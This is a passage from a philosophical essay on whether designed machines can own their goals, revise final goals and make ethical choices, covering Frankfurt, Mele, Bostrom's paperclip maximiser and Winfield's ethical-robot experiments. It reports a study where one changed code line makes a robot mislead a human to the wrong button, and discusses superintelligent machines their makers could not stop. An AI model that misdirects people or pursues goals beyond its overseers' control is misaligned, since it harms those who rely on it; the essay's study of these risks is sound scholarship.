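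Ruling out the table therefore requires looking inside the system. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that any evaluation of whether a system is an agent must draw on both its architecture and its behaviour. This matters for real machines because some critics think language models are not so different from Block's machine. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* discusses Gary Marcus's comparison of them to enormous lookup tables, which can only recombine what is already there, and asks whether a table that can reshuffle millions of entries is still a mere parrot. A language model computes its replies rather than literally storing one for every conversation, and it could hardly answer sentences that nobody has written before if it had to store each reply separately. Researchers can investigate whether this computation passes through anything like a belief about the bridge by changing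 the model's internal states and seeing which answers change.

On List's account, free will still extends to entities that many people would exclude. He thinks great apes probably have it and corporations arguably do, since they too can compare options and act on their goals. Free will alone would not make them open to blame, because List also requires moral cognition for that. Free will in List's sense is also a weaker condition than Bertolini's strong autonomy, because the drone that guards a coastline could have it while serving only its operators' goal.

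## Goals of one's own, and whether a designed machine can have them

When its battery falls to 20 per cent, the grocery robot leaves its route, drives to a charging point and plugs itself in without being told to. A courier who stops work to eat lunch does something similar, and nobody doubts that the wish to eat is her own. Whether recharging is the robot's own goal depends on what makes a goal belong to the agent that pursues it. Philosophers have tried to explain this in terms of what the agent thinks of its desires, what its body needs, and how it acquired those desires.

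### Endorsing a desire

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people are unusual in having desires about their desires. He imagined two addicts who crave a drug equally. One hates his craving and wishes something else would move him, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. When they take the drug, only the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, and he included animals and very young children. Hakli and Mäkelä quote a similar idea from Gerald Dworkin, who defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's preferences and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values.

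By this standard the robot is a wanton. It goes to the charger because a rule ranks a low battery above a late delivery, and it has no attitude towards the rule. Its engineers could give it something like an attitude by adding a second program that compares weeks of early charging with weeks of late charging. If early charging yielded more deliveries, the program would mark the rule "keep", and the robot would then have a sort of preference about a preference. But hardly anyone would say that this made charging its own goal, because the second program only serves the company's interest in deliveries.

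People face a version of the same difficulty. If a desire becomes a person's own when she endorses it, something has to make the endorsement her own, and a third layer of desires would only raise the question again. Frankfurt later answered that a person can be wholehearted, meaning she has no doubt left for a further layer to resolve. He also held that it doesn't matter how she came to identify with her desires. On his view, a robot whose engineers gave it wholehearted values could therefore own them, provided it had the reflective attitudes he described and not just a program that prints "keep".

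### Keeping oneself going

The philosopher Pim Haselager (2005) based ownership of goals on the body instead. He thought a system could own a goal it had not chosen and could not ignore, if the goal mattered to its success or failure. According to a summary on the Institutional Robotics blog, he held that a robot owns its goals when they arise from an ongoing joint attempt by its body and control system to maintain homeostasis, the stable internal conditions a system needs to keep working. On this view, a robot that regulates its energy level is in some way pursuing a goal of its own.

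This fits hunger well. Nobody chooses to be hungry, but a person's hunger is her own whether or not she approves of it, because she will die without food. The grocery robot has much less at stake. If its battery runs out, it stops, and when someone charges it a week later, it works as well as before.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) give a stricter version of the biological account in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They define an autonomous system as a set of processes that sustain one another, each of which would tend to run down without the others. A living cell, for example, makes the membrane that holds in the chemicals that make the membrane. They note that roboticists use "autonomous" loosely, sometimes meaning only that a robot recharges itself. In their view, if a designer has fully specified what a robot is and the robot cannot rebuild itself, its goals remain the designer's,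 however adaptable its behaviour. Charging keeps the grocery robot moving but doesn't make or repair its motors, casing or software.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it would be absurd to say it has goals. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, explains how Di Paolo and others exclude such cases. A bacterium that swims towards glucose regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to what is better or worse for its survival, which a flame doesn't do. On the definition Tomczyk adopts, an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. None of these conditions explicitly requires an agent to be alive, and she suggests that an artificial system that met them would work like an organism without being one. Defenders of biological accounts disagree among themselves about this. Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency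 and the possibility of artificial agents*, examines their criticisms of attempts to create agents by giving robots bodies. Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in strong artificial autonomy, but they think designers would have to set up the materials and conditions for the machine to form itself, rather than specify it themselves.

Even then, Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, would trace the machine's goals back to people. If scientists built artificial organisms that reproduced, she argues, the research project's overall goals would explain why the organisms did so. Letting them breed might, for instance, take fewer resources than making each generation from scratch. Any goals that such systems set for themselves would be sub-goals of the project's. But we can explain why a creature exists, or why it has certain abilities, without identifying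 its own goals. A sheep bred for its wool, for example, still looks for grass on its own behalf.

The more serious limitation of the biological account is that survival covers so little of what people care about. A hunger striker's hunger belongs to her in Haselager's sense, but the protest that endangers her body seems more her own. Di Paolo and Iizuka recognise that goals also come from elsewhere. They describe someone who puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window and notices that the garden needs work. For a moment she had no definite goal, and a small event helped her form one. Most robots, including the grocery robot, are always either carrying out a task or recovering from a breakdown in it, so they have no such moment in which to form a new goal.

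### How the values got there

The third account begins with a story by Alfred Mele, which Hakli and Mäkelä retell. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as Ann does, and she approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

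On Frankfurt's account, Beth's new values are as fully her own as Ann's are. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on history, and a value isn't a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her judgement. The robot's charging rule does badly by this standard, because engineers wrote it into a machine that had no judgement. But nobody acquires hunger by exercising judgement either, so the historical account needs a more precise condition to distinguish the robot's case from the courier's.

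Hakli and Mäkelä take such a condition from Mele and use it to argue that robots cannot be responsible for what they do. Roboticists tend to answer that they will build any missing capacity into the next generation, so Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those with the best support. Their argument then has the following steps:

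1. An agent is responsible for its actions only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent doesn't hold a value authentically if the value is "compelled", meaning that the agent can't shed it and didn't arrange to be in that position.
3. Every robot needs some aim from its programmers, because otherwise nothing would move it to act, or even to learn.
4. The robot can't shed that aim.
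5. The aim is therefore compelled, and this undermines the robot's responsibility for any action rooted in it.

Shedding a value means eradicating it or weakening it considerably. An agent can't shed a value, in the relevant sense, if her own psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could shed it. The third step draws on reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training that taught the grocery robot to collect taps. The reward that the makers chose guides everything such a program learns, even when its behaviour surprises them.

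Hakli and Mäkelä first compared robots with groups such as companies. Mäkelä had argued that it is unfair to blame a company itself, because its members supply the purpose at the core of its values and it can act only through them. That argument doesn't fully apply to robots, which eventually act without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä rely instead on the origin of a robot's values.

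#### Human upbringing

Human beings also owe their values to genes, parents and accidents. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but argue that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he goes through a crisis, gives up nearly all his beliefs and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him his values but left him able to abandon them. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that anyone can even imagine the same story about a robot.

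But something had to move the son to change. It was his growing discomfort with killing, and he didn't choose to be capable of that discomfort. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent, so it could be evolution as well as an engineer, and the son's reaction was compelled if he couldn't shed it. Infants are born wanting food, warmth and company, and would learn very little if they weren't, so the third step of the argument is true of them too. Either the son's rejection of war is inauthentic, because it grew out of a reaction he couldn't shed, or people can build authentic values on foundations they did not choose and cannot remove. If people can do that, a robot might be able to do it too.

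Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that an infant's drives determine much less about its later life than a reward determines about a robot's. This is surely true of a robot that learned to collect taps. But the difference is one of degree, and engineers could reduce it by giving a robot several broad aims that sometimes conflict. It is also doubtful that every robot has an aim it can't shed. A reward shapes a machine during training and need not become one of the finished machine's aims. Once the grocery robot's training ends, the engineers can switch off the scoring, leaving a network with whatever dispositions it has acquired. Someone would have to study the network to find out whether these include an aim that the robot can't shed.

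#### The instant agent

Suppose that lightning strikes a marsh and, by coincidence, creates a woman with the values, knowledge and reasoning ability of a thoughtful forty-year-old. Philosophers call such a being an instant agent. Nobody raised, trained or brainwashed her, because she has no past. A minute later she sees a child drowning, considers the risk, and wades in. If she acts freely, an agent can own values that she didn't acquire through years of reflection. If she doesn't, because she came into existence with her values, it is hard to say how long she would have to live with them before they became hers.

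Mele discusses a similar being in a passage that Hakli and Mäkelä quote. He imagines that a devil creates an agent with certain unsheddable values already in place. He admits that the devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its mental life, since it had none at the time, but he still regards the values as compelled. It matters that they are unsheddable. If the woman from the marsh can revise her values, Mele's condition gives no reason to deny that they are her own, and it gives no reason to deny this of a robot that left the factory with revisable adult values either. Hakli and Mäkelä write as if a robot's having been engineered were enough to undermine its responsibility. Their premises support a narrower conclusion, which is that engineers undermine it by installing values the robot can't revise. (Beth's case may seem worse than the robot's partly because she already had values of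 her own, and the dean destroyed them.)

### Made for a purpose

Bertolini reports a more sweeping argument from Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed, according to which the very idea of an artificial moral agent contradicts itself. It relies on Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that forbids, among other things, treating a rational being merely as a means:

1. Moral agents stand on the same level as one another, so each must be able to pursue ends of its own and not just serve somebody else's.
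2. People create an artificial system for a purpose, and no decision by the system can undo that status.
3. If the maker instead decides to create it as an end in itself, the decision is still the maker's, and the maker is responsible for it.
4. Either way, the fundamental decision about what the system is belongs to a human, so the system isn't free and can't be a moral agent.

Parents also have children for purposes. A farmer may want someone to take over the farm, and a couple may conceive a second child partly because its cells could save the first. The farmer's daughter can't change why he had her, but she can sell the farm. The original purpose is a fixed fact about the past, and it doesn't follow that the daughter, or a machine, has to keep serving it. The third step applies equally to parents who want a child for her own sake. They are responsible for having her, but if she robs a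 bank at forty, nobody thinks their decision shows that she didn't do it freely.

Suppose a workshop makes an exact duplicate of the instant agent, the woman from the marsh, to hire out as a lifeguard. The duplicate can learn what she was made for, decide that she dislikes the work, and leave. If the original is free, it is hard to name any ability the duplicate lacks.

Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed might reply that freedom is a standing among persons, not an ability, and that the workshop has denied her this standing. But wrongly denying a person's standing, as slaveholders did, doesn't abolish it. Under Kant's principle, using a rational being merely as a means is wrong because of what that being already is. The principle may well imply that the workshop was wrong to make a woman for hire, but it can't show that she isn't a moral agent. Bertolini himself allows that some people will find the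 argument insufficient and hold that such a machine, if built, ought to have legal rights and duties.

### A tool or a danger

Bertolini therefore asks whether anyone should build such a machine, if it were possible. He quotes the philosopher Dieter Sturma's remark that if an artificial person asked why we had created it, we would be hardly better prepared to answer than Dr Frankenstein was. In Bertolini's view, a robot that could only do what humans consider moral would be a mere tool. But if engineers leave it free, it may choose badly, or form an idea of the good that conflicts with ours, much as choices that benefit humans can harm animals. Such robots would be built to exceed human abilities, so their makers might be unable to stop them.

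Compatibilists hold that a friend who would certainly return a lost wallet can still be free, and they can likewise deny that a reliably moral robot would be a mere tool. In a reply to Totschnig, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis similarly argues that people might be able to build a machine that is both fully autonomous and friendly, if fixed values can limit such a machine's options and people can both impose those values and specify them accurately.

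The danger is harder to dismiss. People take a risk whenever they have children, since some children grow up to do terrible things. But a child starts out weak, grows slowly, and lives among people of roughly equal strength who can restrain her. A machine far more capable than anyone around it would have no such equals. This is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't affect whether the machine would be free.

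As White recounts in *Autonomous Reboot*, Ryan Tonkens (2009) turned the dilemma into a Kantian challenge to machine ethics. A moral agent in Kant's sense must be rational and free, and Tonkens infers that it can sometimes act immorally. Machine ethicists, he says, want a robot that always acts ethically. If they build one, its rules determine everything it does, so it isn't a Kantian agent. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that could not withhold fire when given sound orders to shoot. If they build a Kantian agent instead, they violate the categorical imperative by creating it merely as a means. They would also owe it respect, and rights like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes they don't wish to grant.

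White agrees that the goal of a perfectly reliable moral machine is un-Kantian, but would question that goal rather than give up on artificial moral agents. White compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children and don't expect them to be finished from the start. White argues that we would have to grant rights to machines of the right kind, and even that under Kant's ethics we have a duty to create fully autonomous artificial agents. The last claim is surprising, since few people believe they have a duty to have children.

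A more modest reply to Tonkens is that Kant forbids treating a rational being *merely* as a means. An engineer who hoped that a machine would help her, but left it free to refuse, would also be treating it as an end, just as the farmer does if he lets his daughter sell the farm. Machine ethicists' reluctance to grant a machine rights is not evidence that it wouldn't deserve them.

### Designed human beings

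Some well-known thought experiments put human beings in the position of a designed robot. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument concerns Professor Plum, who murders someone for personal gain. In every case Plum endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and meets the other conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. The cases differ in what made him reason so selfishly:

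1. Neuroscientists intervene in his brain from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks Plum obviously isn't responsible when neuroscientists intervene from moment to moment. He finds no difference between successive cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. He concludes that the ordinary, determined Plum isn't responsible either, and that no one is if determinism is true.

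In Mele's zygote argument, the only designer is Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a particular event to happen thirty years later. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom and places it in a woman, having worked out that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will deliberate rationally, act on his own judgement, and so bring about the event. The first premise is that Ernie isn't free, because of how Diana produced his zygote. The second is that, as far as freedom is concerned, his zygote's origin does not differ significantly from that of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe. It follows that nobody in such a universe is free, though Mele himself does not endorse this conclusion.

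A company that built a robot with adult powers of reasoning, and foresaw what it would do with them, would resemble Diana. If her design deprives Ernie of freedom, the company's design should deprive the robot of it too. But by Mele's second premise, people with ordinary origins in a deterministic world would then also be unfree. If those people are free instead, the same premise implies that Ernie is free, and it is hard to say why a robot that can do everything he can isn't. Anyone who treats humans as free and robots as unfree therefore has to find some difference between them other than design.

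The robot doesn't have less control than we do just because somebody intended it to act as it does and nobody intended our actions. If a freak storm had put together exactly the same zygote, Ernie's life would have gone exactly the same way, and he would have had just as much control over it. Hakli and Mäkelä can't appeal to intention in any case, because they allow that an agent can be compelled without anyone compelling it.

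A company's continuing power over its robot seems more important. If the company can rewrite the robot's values whenever it dislikes the robot's decisions, the robot is in much the same position as the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists keep adjusting. But the company could give up that power, so this problem applies only to machines that someone still controls.

Libertarians will say that human choices are undetermined, and that the four cases and the zygote case therefore don't describe us. That would distinguish us from a deterministic robot, but the robot's makers could remove the difference by adding a noise chip, and the luck objection would then apply to both us and the robot. The most promising difference emerged from Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. Ernie can presumably change his mind about what matters in life, and if no machine could do that, robots would be unfree in a way that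 he isn't.

### Whether a machine could revise its final goals

Several writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a rational machine would never change its final goal. Totschnig, who disagrees, calls their reasoning the finality argument. On their view, a rational agent evaluates every action by its final goal, and giving up a goal is usually a poor way of achieving it. Suppose the grocery robot's only goal is to make deliveries, and it expects to make 10,000 more. If it took up guiding tourists, it would make 8,000 fewer, so it would reject the change however many tourists it could help. Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine with the goal of making paper clips. It becomes far more intelligent than humans and turns the whole universe into paper clips without ever questioning its goal. These writers also find hope in the argument, because it implies that a machine with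 the goal of serving humanity would always serve it.

Totschnig considers two quick replies to the finality argument and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people sometimes reorient their lives, as when someone abandons a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left humans with a muddle of instincts and social influences, so she never had a truly final goal to change. The second is that noticing when a goal has become absurd seems a mark of intelligence. Bostrom answers that a machine might think so differently from us that it would see nothing absurd in the goal. Segerdahl (2022), responding to Totschnig's article, suspects that projecting human self-images onto future AI has become a norm in this debate. The participants try to project the right image, that of human general intelligence rather than today's machines, and he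 asks whether that aim makes sense.

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs about the world. An agent has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation can change as it learns. Following the philosopher Petersen, he asks whether a bent wire would still be a paper clip once the machine had used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects whether it considers a goal valid. As Dennis reads him, goals get their authority from values, and a highly intelligent machine would learn or evolve its own values unless it concluded that all values were arbitrary.

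The point about interpretation does little to support Totschnig's argument. If the grocery robot learns that leaving the bags with a neighbour counts as delivering them, it understands its old goal better and hasn't adopted a new one. Dennis adds that Bostrom evidently has in mind a machine with a rigid definition of a paper clip. She finds it hard to imagine a machine both superintelligent and so rigid, but she isn't convinced that this shows it couldn't exist.

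The point about validity would give him a stronger argument, but it faces an objection. To reject a goal, an agent must judge it by some standard. Suppose the robot gives up deliveries because it values helping people and decides that tourists need help more than shoppers do. Its concern for helping people guided the change, and the robot either got that concern from someone else or chose it by a still higher standard. Dennis describes a machine with a hierarchy of scoring functions, with "serve humanity" near the top and "make paper clips" lower down. Once the world has enough paper clips, the higher function replaces the lower one. She expects Totschnig to deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its top function can't change. But if every revision requires a higher standard, the series of standards must either end in one the agent did not choose or go on forever.

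Dennis has her own reasons for rejecting the finality argument. No machine can have a perfect model of the world, so one might choose an action that unexpectedly alters its scoring function. Some machines also don't always pick the action with the highest expected score. They settle for a good enough action when time is short, or prefer a safe option to a risky one, and such a machine might occasionally change its goals on purpose. A machine's goals could change in these ways, but a goal changed by a miscalculation is no more the machine's own than one changed by a power surge. Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable ultimate standard. A machine that always served humanity, but took up and dropped all sorts of projects to do so, would seem fully autonomous to many people, and she doesn't think they would obviously be wrong.

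The regress of standards resembles the regress of endorsements in Frankfurt's account, and it is as much a problem for people as for machines. The soldier's son judged war by the suffering it caused, but he didn't choose to care about suffering by applying a higher standard. People may not need a single standard at the top, however. The son might judge his loyalty to his father by the suffering it causes, and at another time judge his horror of violence by what loyalty requires. Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. If values work similarly, a person can revise any of them in light of the others, although she began with some she didn't choose and can never revise them all at once.

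Engineers could try to build a machine like this, with several broad aims and the ability to weaken or drop any aim that conflicted badly enough with the others. Defenders of the finality argument might reply that its method of weighing the aims was itself a fixed final goal. Dennis mentions a similar idea, that a machine's more complicated ways of deciding can be treated as approximations to one very complicated utility function. But one could also describe the soldier's son as maximising a single elaborate score all his life, and he would still have changed his mind about war.

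Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, considered full autonomy in machines an attractive but abstract exercise. They pointed out that artificial agents worked in specialised domains and couldn't form the general picture of the world that Totschnig's argument requires. Even robots that chose their own tasks did so under a general goal, such as "be curious", that people had given them. General-purpose models have since weakened the point about specialised domains, but broad knowledge does not by itself enable a machine to revise its final goals.

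To revise a goal, a machine would need preferences stable enough for a change in them to be more than noise, and reasons for the change. Bertolini suggests that a robot would show intention if it could develop rational explanations for its actions. But the robot would have revised its own goal only if the reasons it gave were what led it to change. If a faulty software update changed a delivery robot's destination so that it guided tourists instead, and a language model then composed a speech about why tourists matter more, the speech would not explain the change.

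## Making an ethical choice

A cash machine checks that a customer has enough money in her account before it pays her, and the rescue robot estimates how many people are in each of two burning rooms before it enters one. Both machines do what a decent person in their place would do. Whether either makes an ethical choice depends on what must happen inside a machine for its action to count as a choice.

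### Moor's four kinds

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor calls any machine that has good or bad effects on people, intended or not, an ethical-impact agent. One of his examples is the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include cash machines and the devices that warn pilots when they are too near the ground.

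An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in various situations, apply general principles to it, and reasonably resolve conflicts between those principles. Moor's examples in 2009 came from fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, whose brains contain laws against harming people. The rescue robot is a much more modest example. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor didn't expect any robot to become a full ethical agent in the foreseeable future.

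Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, notes that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. If engineers give the grocery robot a rule against using the high street when children are leaving school, it is an implicit agent. If it also avoids playgrounds and hospital entrances because it estimates the risk to pedestrians on every route and weighs that risk against a late delivery, it is closer to an explicit one.

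Writers usually reserve strong autonomy for full ethical agents, as opposed to explicit ones, but they differ about what sets full agents apart. Moor lists metaphysical features. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2022) instead bases the distinction on whether a machine can choose the principles and goals that guide its life. On this view, autonomous weapons can malfunction or make mistakes but can't commit war crimes, because they get their goals from us.

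A chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, and Moor saw no reason why a robot with the right information, and an acceptable way of processing it, couldn't make good ethical decisions without them too. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, Torrance proposes a "paraethics", a set of standards that would keep robots' conduct close to acceptable human conduct even if robots could never be moral agents in the strict sense.

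### A robot that simulates a rescue

The roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues built a small robot that would sometimes put itself at risk to save another. As Winfield, Blum and Liu explain in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), it has a simulation of itself and its surroundings, in which it can try out actions before taking them. Suppose that the robot and a woman are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot goes through the following steps:

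1. It lists the actions it could take next.
2. For each action, it simulates what would happen to itself and to the woman.
3. It gives each outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10.
4. If the woman would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves her in the least danger.

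| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | she falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | the robot bumps into her |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | she falls in |

The woman's danger score depends on what the robot does, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Its own danger score for this move is 4, when it could have been 0. Without her, it would have turned left or stood still.

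This rule gives the woman absolute priority. The robot would drive into the hole to spare her a danger of 1 if that were the only way. But if she were going to fall in whatever the robot did, all her scores would be 10, so the rule would treat every action as equally safe for her and the robot would look after itself. A person who could do nothing to prevent the fall might at least stay and call for help.

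In the laboratory, the rescuer and the "humans" were all e-pucks, small wheeled research robots. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, which only the rescuer could detect. A laptop restarted the simulation every half-second and ran it at about 600 times real speed. Each run therefore covered about 300 simulated seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions. Because there were so many actions to score, the researchers used a formula that favoured moving towards the rescuer's destination but, when another robot was in danger, gave more weight to moving towards that robot.

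On its own, A avoided the hole every time. In the next trial, a robot standing in for a human drove straight towards the hole, and A left its route to get in the way. The other robot was programmed to avoid obstacles, so in every run it swerved to safety and A went on to its destination.

Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole from equal distances. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that in 33 runs, A saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs, although it clearly had time to save one when it saved neither. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, detecting the other, changing course and arriving too late for either.

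A dithered because each new simulation began without any memory of which robot it had set out to save. Someone who has begun swimming towards one of two drowning people will usually keep going because she has formed an intention, and intentions normally settle a question until something important changes. A had no such intention. Winfield and colleagues attributed its successful rescues to noise, since small differences in where and when the robots started could make one danger appear before the other. So in the only trial that required a choice between two "people", A's choice depended on chance. The researchers could have written a rule for breaking the tie, but they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds rather than engineering ones.

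In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classes robot A as an explicit ethical agent because it evaluates the consequences of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't depart from its programmers' rules or justify its decisions afterwards. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could choose the right action all things considered.

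A seems to fall short of Moor's explicit agents, which deal with many kinds of situation and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. A had one rule for one kind of emergency, and it often did nothing useful when two people had equal claims on it. Unlike the cash machine, though, it predicted how its own conduct would affect someone else. By Moor's definitions, A falls somewhere between an implicit and an explicit agent.

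### Changing one line of code

That ability to predict is as useful for hurting people as for helping them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One played a human who had to go to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played her assistant, which knew the correct button. The assistant inferred from her movement which button she was approaching, and it could go to either button, point at either one, or do nothing. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed.

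The assistant scored each predicted outcome for her and for itself with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the *wrong* button. Someone who ends up on the wrong button has d = 0 and scores about 0.08, while someone a metre away from it scores almost exactly 1. Let q_h be the human's score and q_e the assistant's own. One line of code determined which of these the assistant tried to maximise, and Vanderelst and Winfield ran the experiment with three versions of that line.

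| Version | Maximises | If she heads for the wrong button | If she heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | points out the correct one | does nothing |
| Competitive | q_e | takes the correct one itself | takes it first and blocks her |
| Aggressive | −q_h | does nothing | points her to the wrong one |

Suppose the buttons are a metre apart and she is heading for the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, q_h will be 0.08, and if it points to the correct button, q_h will be about 1. The ethical version points. The aggressive version differs only in that the sign of q_h is reversed, so the same two outcomes score −0.08 and about −1, and it lets her make her mistake.

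The helpful version may still have been ethical to some extent. Knowing what other people want and fear is useful to a torturer as well as to a nurse, and we don't think the nurse is less kind because of that. Mele's story of Beth, whose dean has her brainwashed, suggests that someone who knew enough could change a person's values from outside too. But the nurse's concern for her patients is connected to her memories, friendships and opinion of herself, so a change in it would conflict with much else in her mind. Nothing else in the assistant conflicted with the minus sign, because although it predicted that the woman would lose, its only attitude to her losing was the number in that line.

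The result made Winfield and Vanderelst more cautious about building such robots. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, while calling for laws against their misuse. In the final version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots that people's safety depends on. They worried that a manufacturer might exploit its customers, that users might change the settings, and above all that someone might hack the ethical rules of a whole fleet of cars. Cars without ethical rules can be hacked too, but they argued that such cars are much harder to turn into weapons because no small set of rules governs what they do.

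Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project, by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, that had given real robots even limited moral principles. Most other work was theoretical or simulated, and existing designs relied on logic. Some researchers came to doubt the aim itself. According to Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), Amanda Sharkey reviewed the research and concluded that it would be better to keep robots away from ethical decisions than to keep trying to improve how they make them. Language models have since changed the engineering problem. The programmers of the 2014 robot had to specify that falling into a hole was bad, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what is bad and why. It is uncertain whether anything in the model corresponds to caring about what is bad.

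### Doing right because it is right

Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the correct change, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but not because it is right, and he would presumably cheat the child if it paid. Moor has this distinction in mind when he says that explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. His comparison with chess doesn't support this claim, because a move that forces checkmate wins the game whatever the player's reason for making it. The success of chess programs suggests only that a machine could reach the right decisions.

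In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis draws a related distinction between the reasons why someone does something and the reasons *for which* he does it. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping explains his absence, but it is not a reason for which he stayed away. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, it is a reason for which he acts. The predicted fall explains why Winfield's robot left its route. On Davidson's theory, the robot would also have acted for that reason if its preference for lower danger scores counted as a pro-attitude and its prediction counted as a belief.

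Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that machines can act for reasons, and argue against autonomous weapons on that basis. They argue separately that moral judgement can't be reduced to a set of rules for a machine to follow, citing John Stuart Mill, who thought human affairs too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Moor answers a similar worry by arguing that people behave ethically without an algorithm that settles every case, and that a robot might use a procedure equivalent to theirs. This reply is fairly persuasive now that engineers can train machines on examples instead of writing out rules.

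The argument about reasons is supposed to work even if a machine's decisions are as good as a human soldier's. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. An agent that decides whether people live or die ought to decide for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the action. This requires something like a belief about what counts as a reason, or at least that the consideration strike the agent as important.
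3. Machines cannot have attitudes of either sort.
4. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting a machine make such decisions, however well it makes them.

In support of the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopathic soldier, who doesn't appreciate moral reasons, and a racist soldier, who fights out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, even if he never broke a rule. They accept that autonomous weapons could still be justified, despite this objection, if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

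The view held by Purves and colleagues has an awkward consequence. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. If engineers gave it sensors and software that let it spare civilians, it would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection would apply to the improved mine and not to the ordinary one, though they think the improved mine might still be better overall. But it is hard to believe that the ability to spare civilians counts against a mine at all.

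*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that the argument compares machines with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but some won't. According to this reply, it is morally better to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than to send troops who might. The reply works well against the example of the racist soldier, since a machine has no hatred to act on. It works less well against the example of the sociopath, who is disturbing because moral reasons do not influence him, since they presumably do not influence the machine either.

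The third premise is the most doubtful. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* observes that a military robot would be useful only if it could make the distinctions a soldier has to make, such as between combatants and noncombatants. A robot that holds its fire because it classifies someone as a civilian is responding to the fact that makes holding fire right. Purves and colleagues could answer that the robot registers this fact without *taking* it as a reason, but they would then need to explain the difference. If taking it as a reason means weighing the fact against other considerations, in new situations as well as familiar ones, a machine might be able to do it. If it means feeling that civilians matter, the argument depends on whether moral agency requires consciousness.

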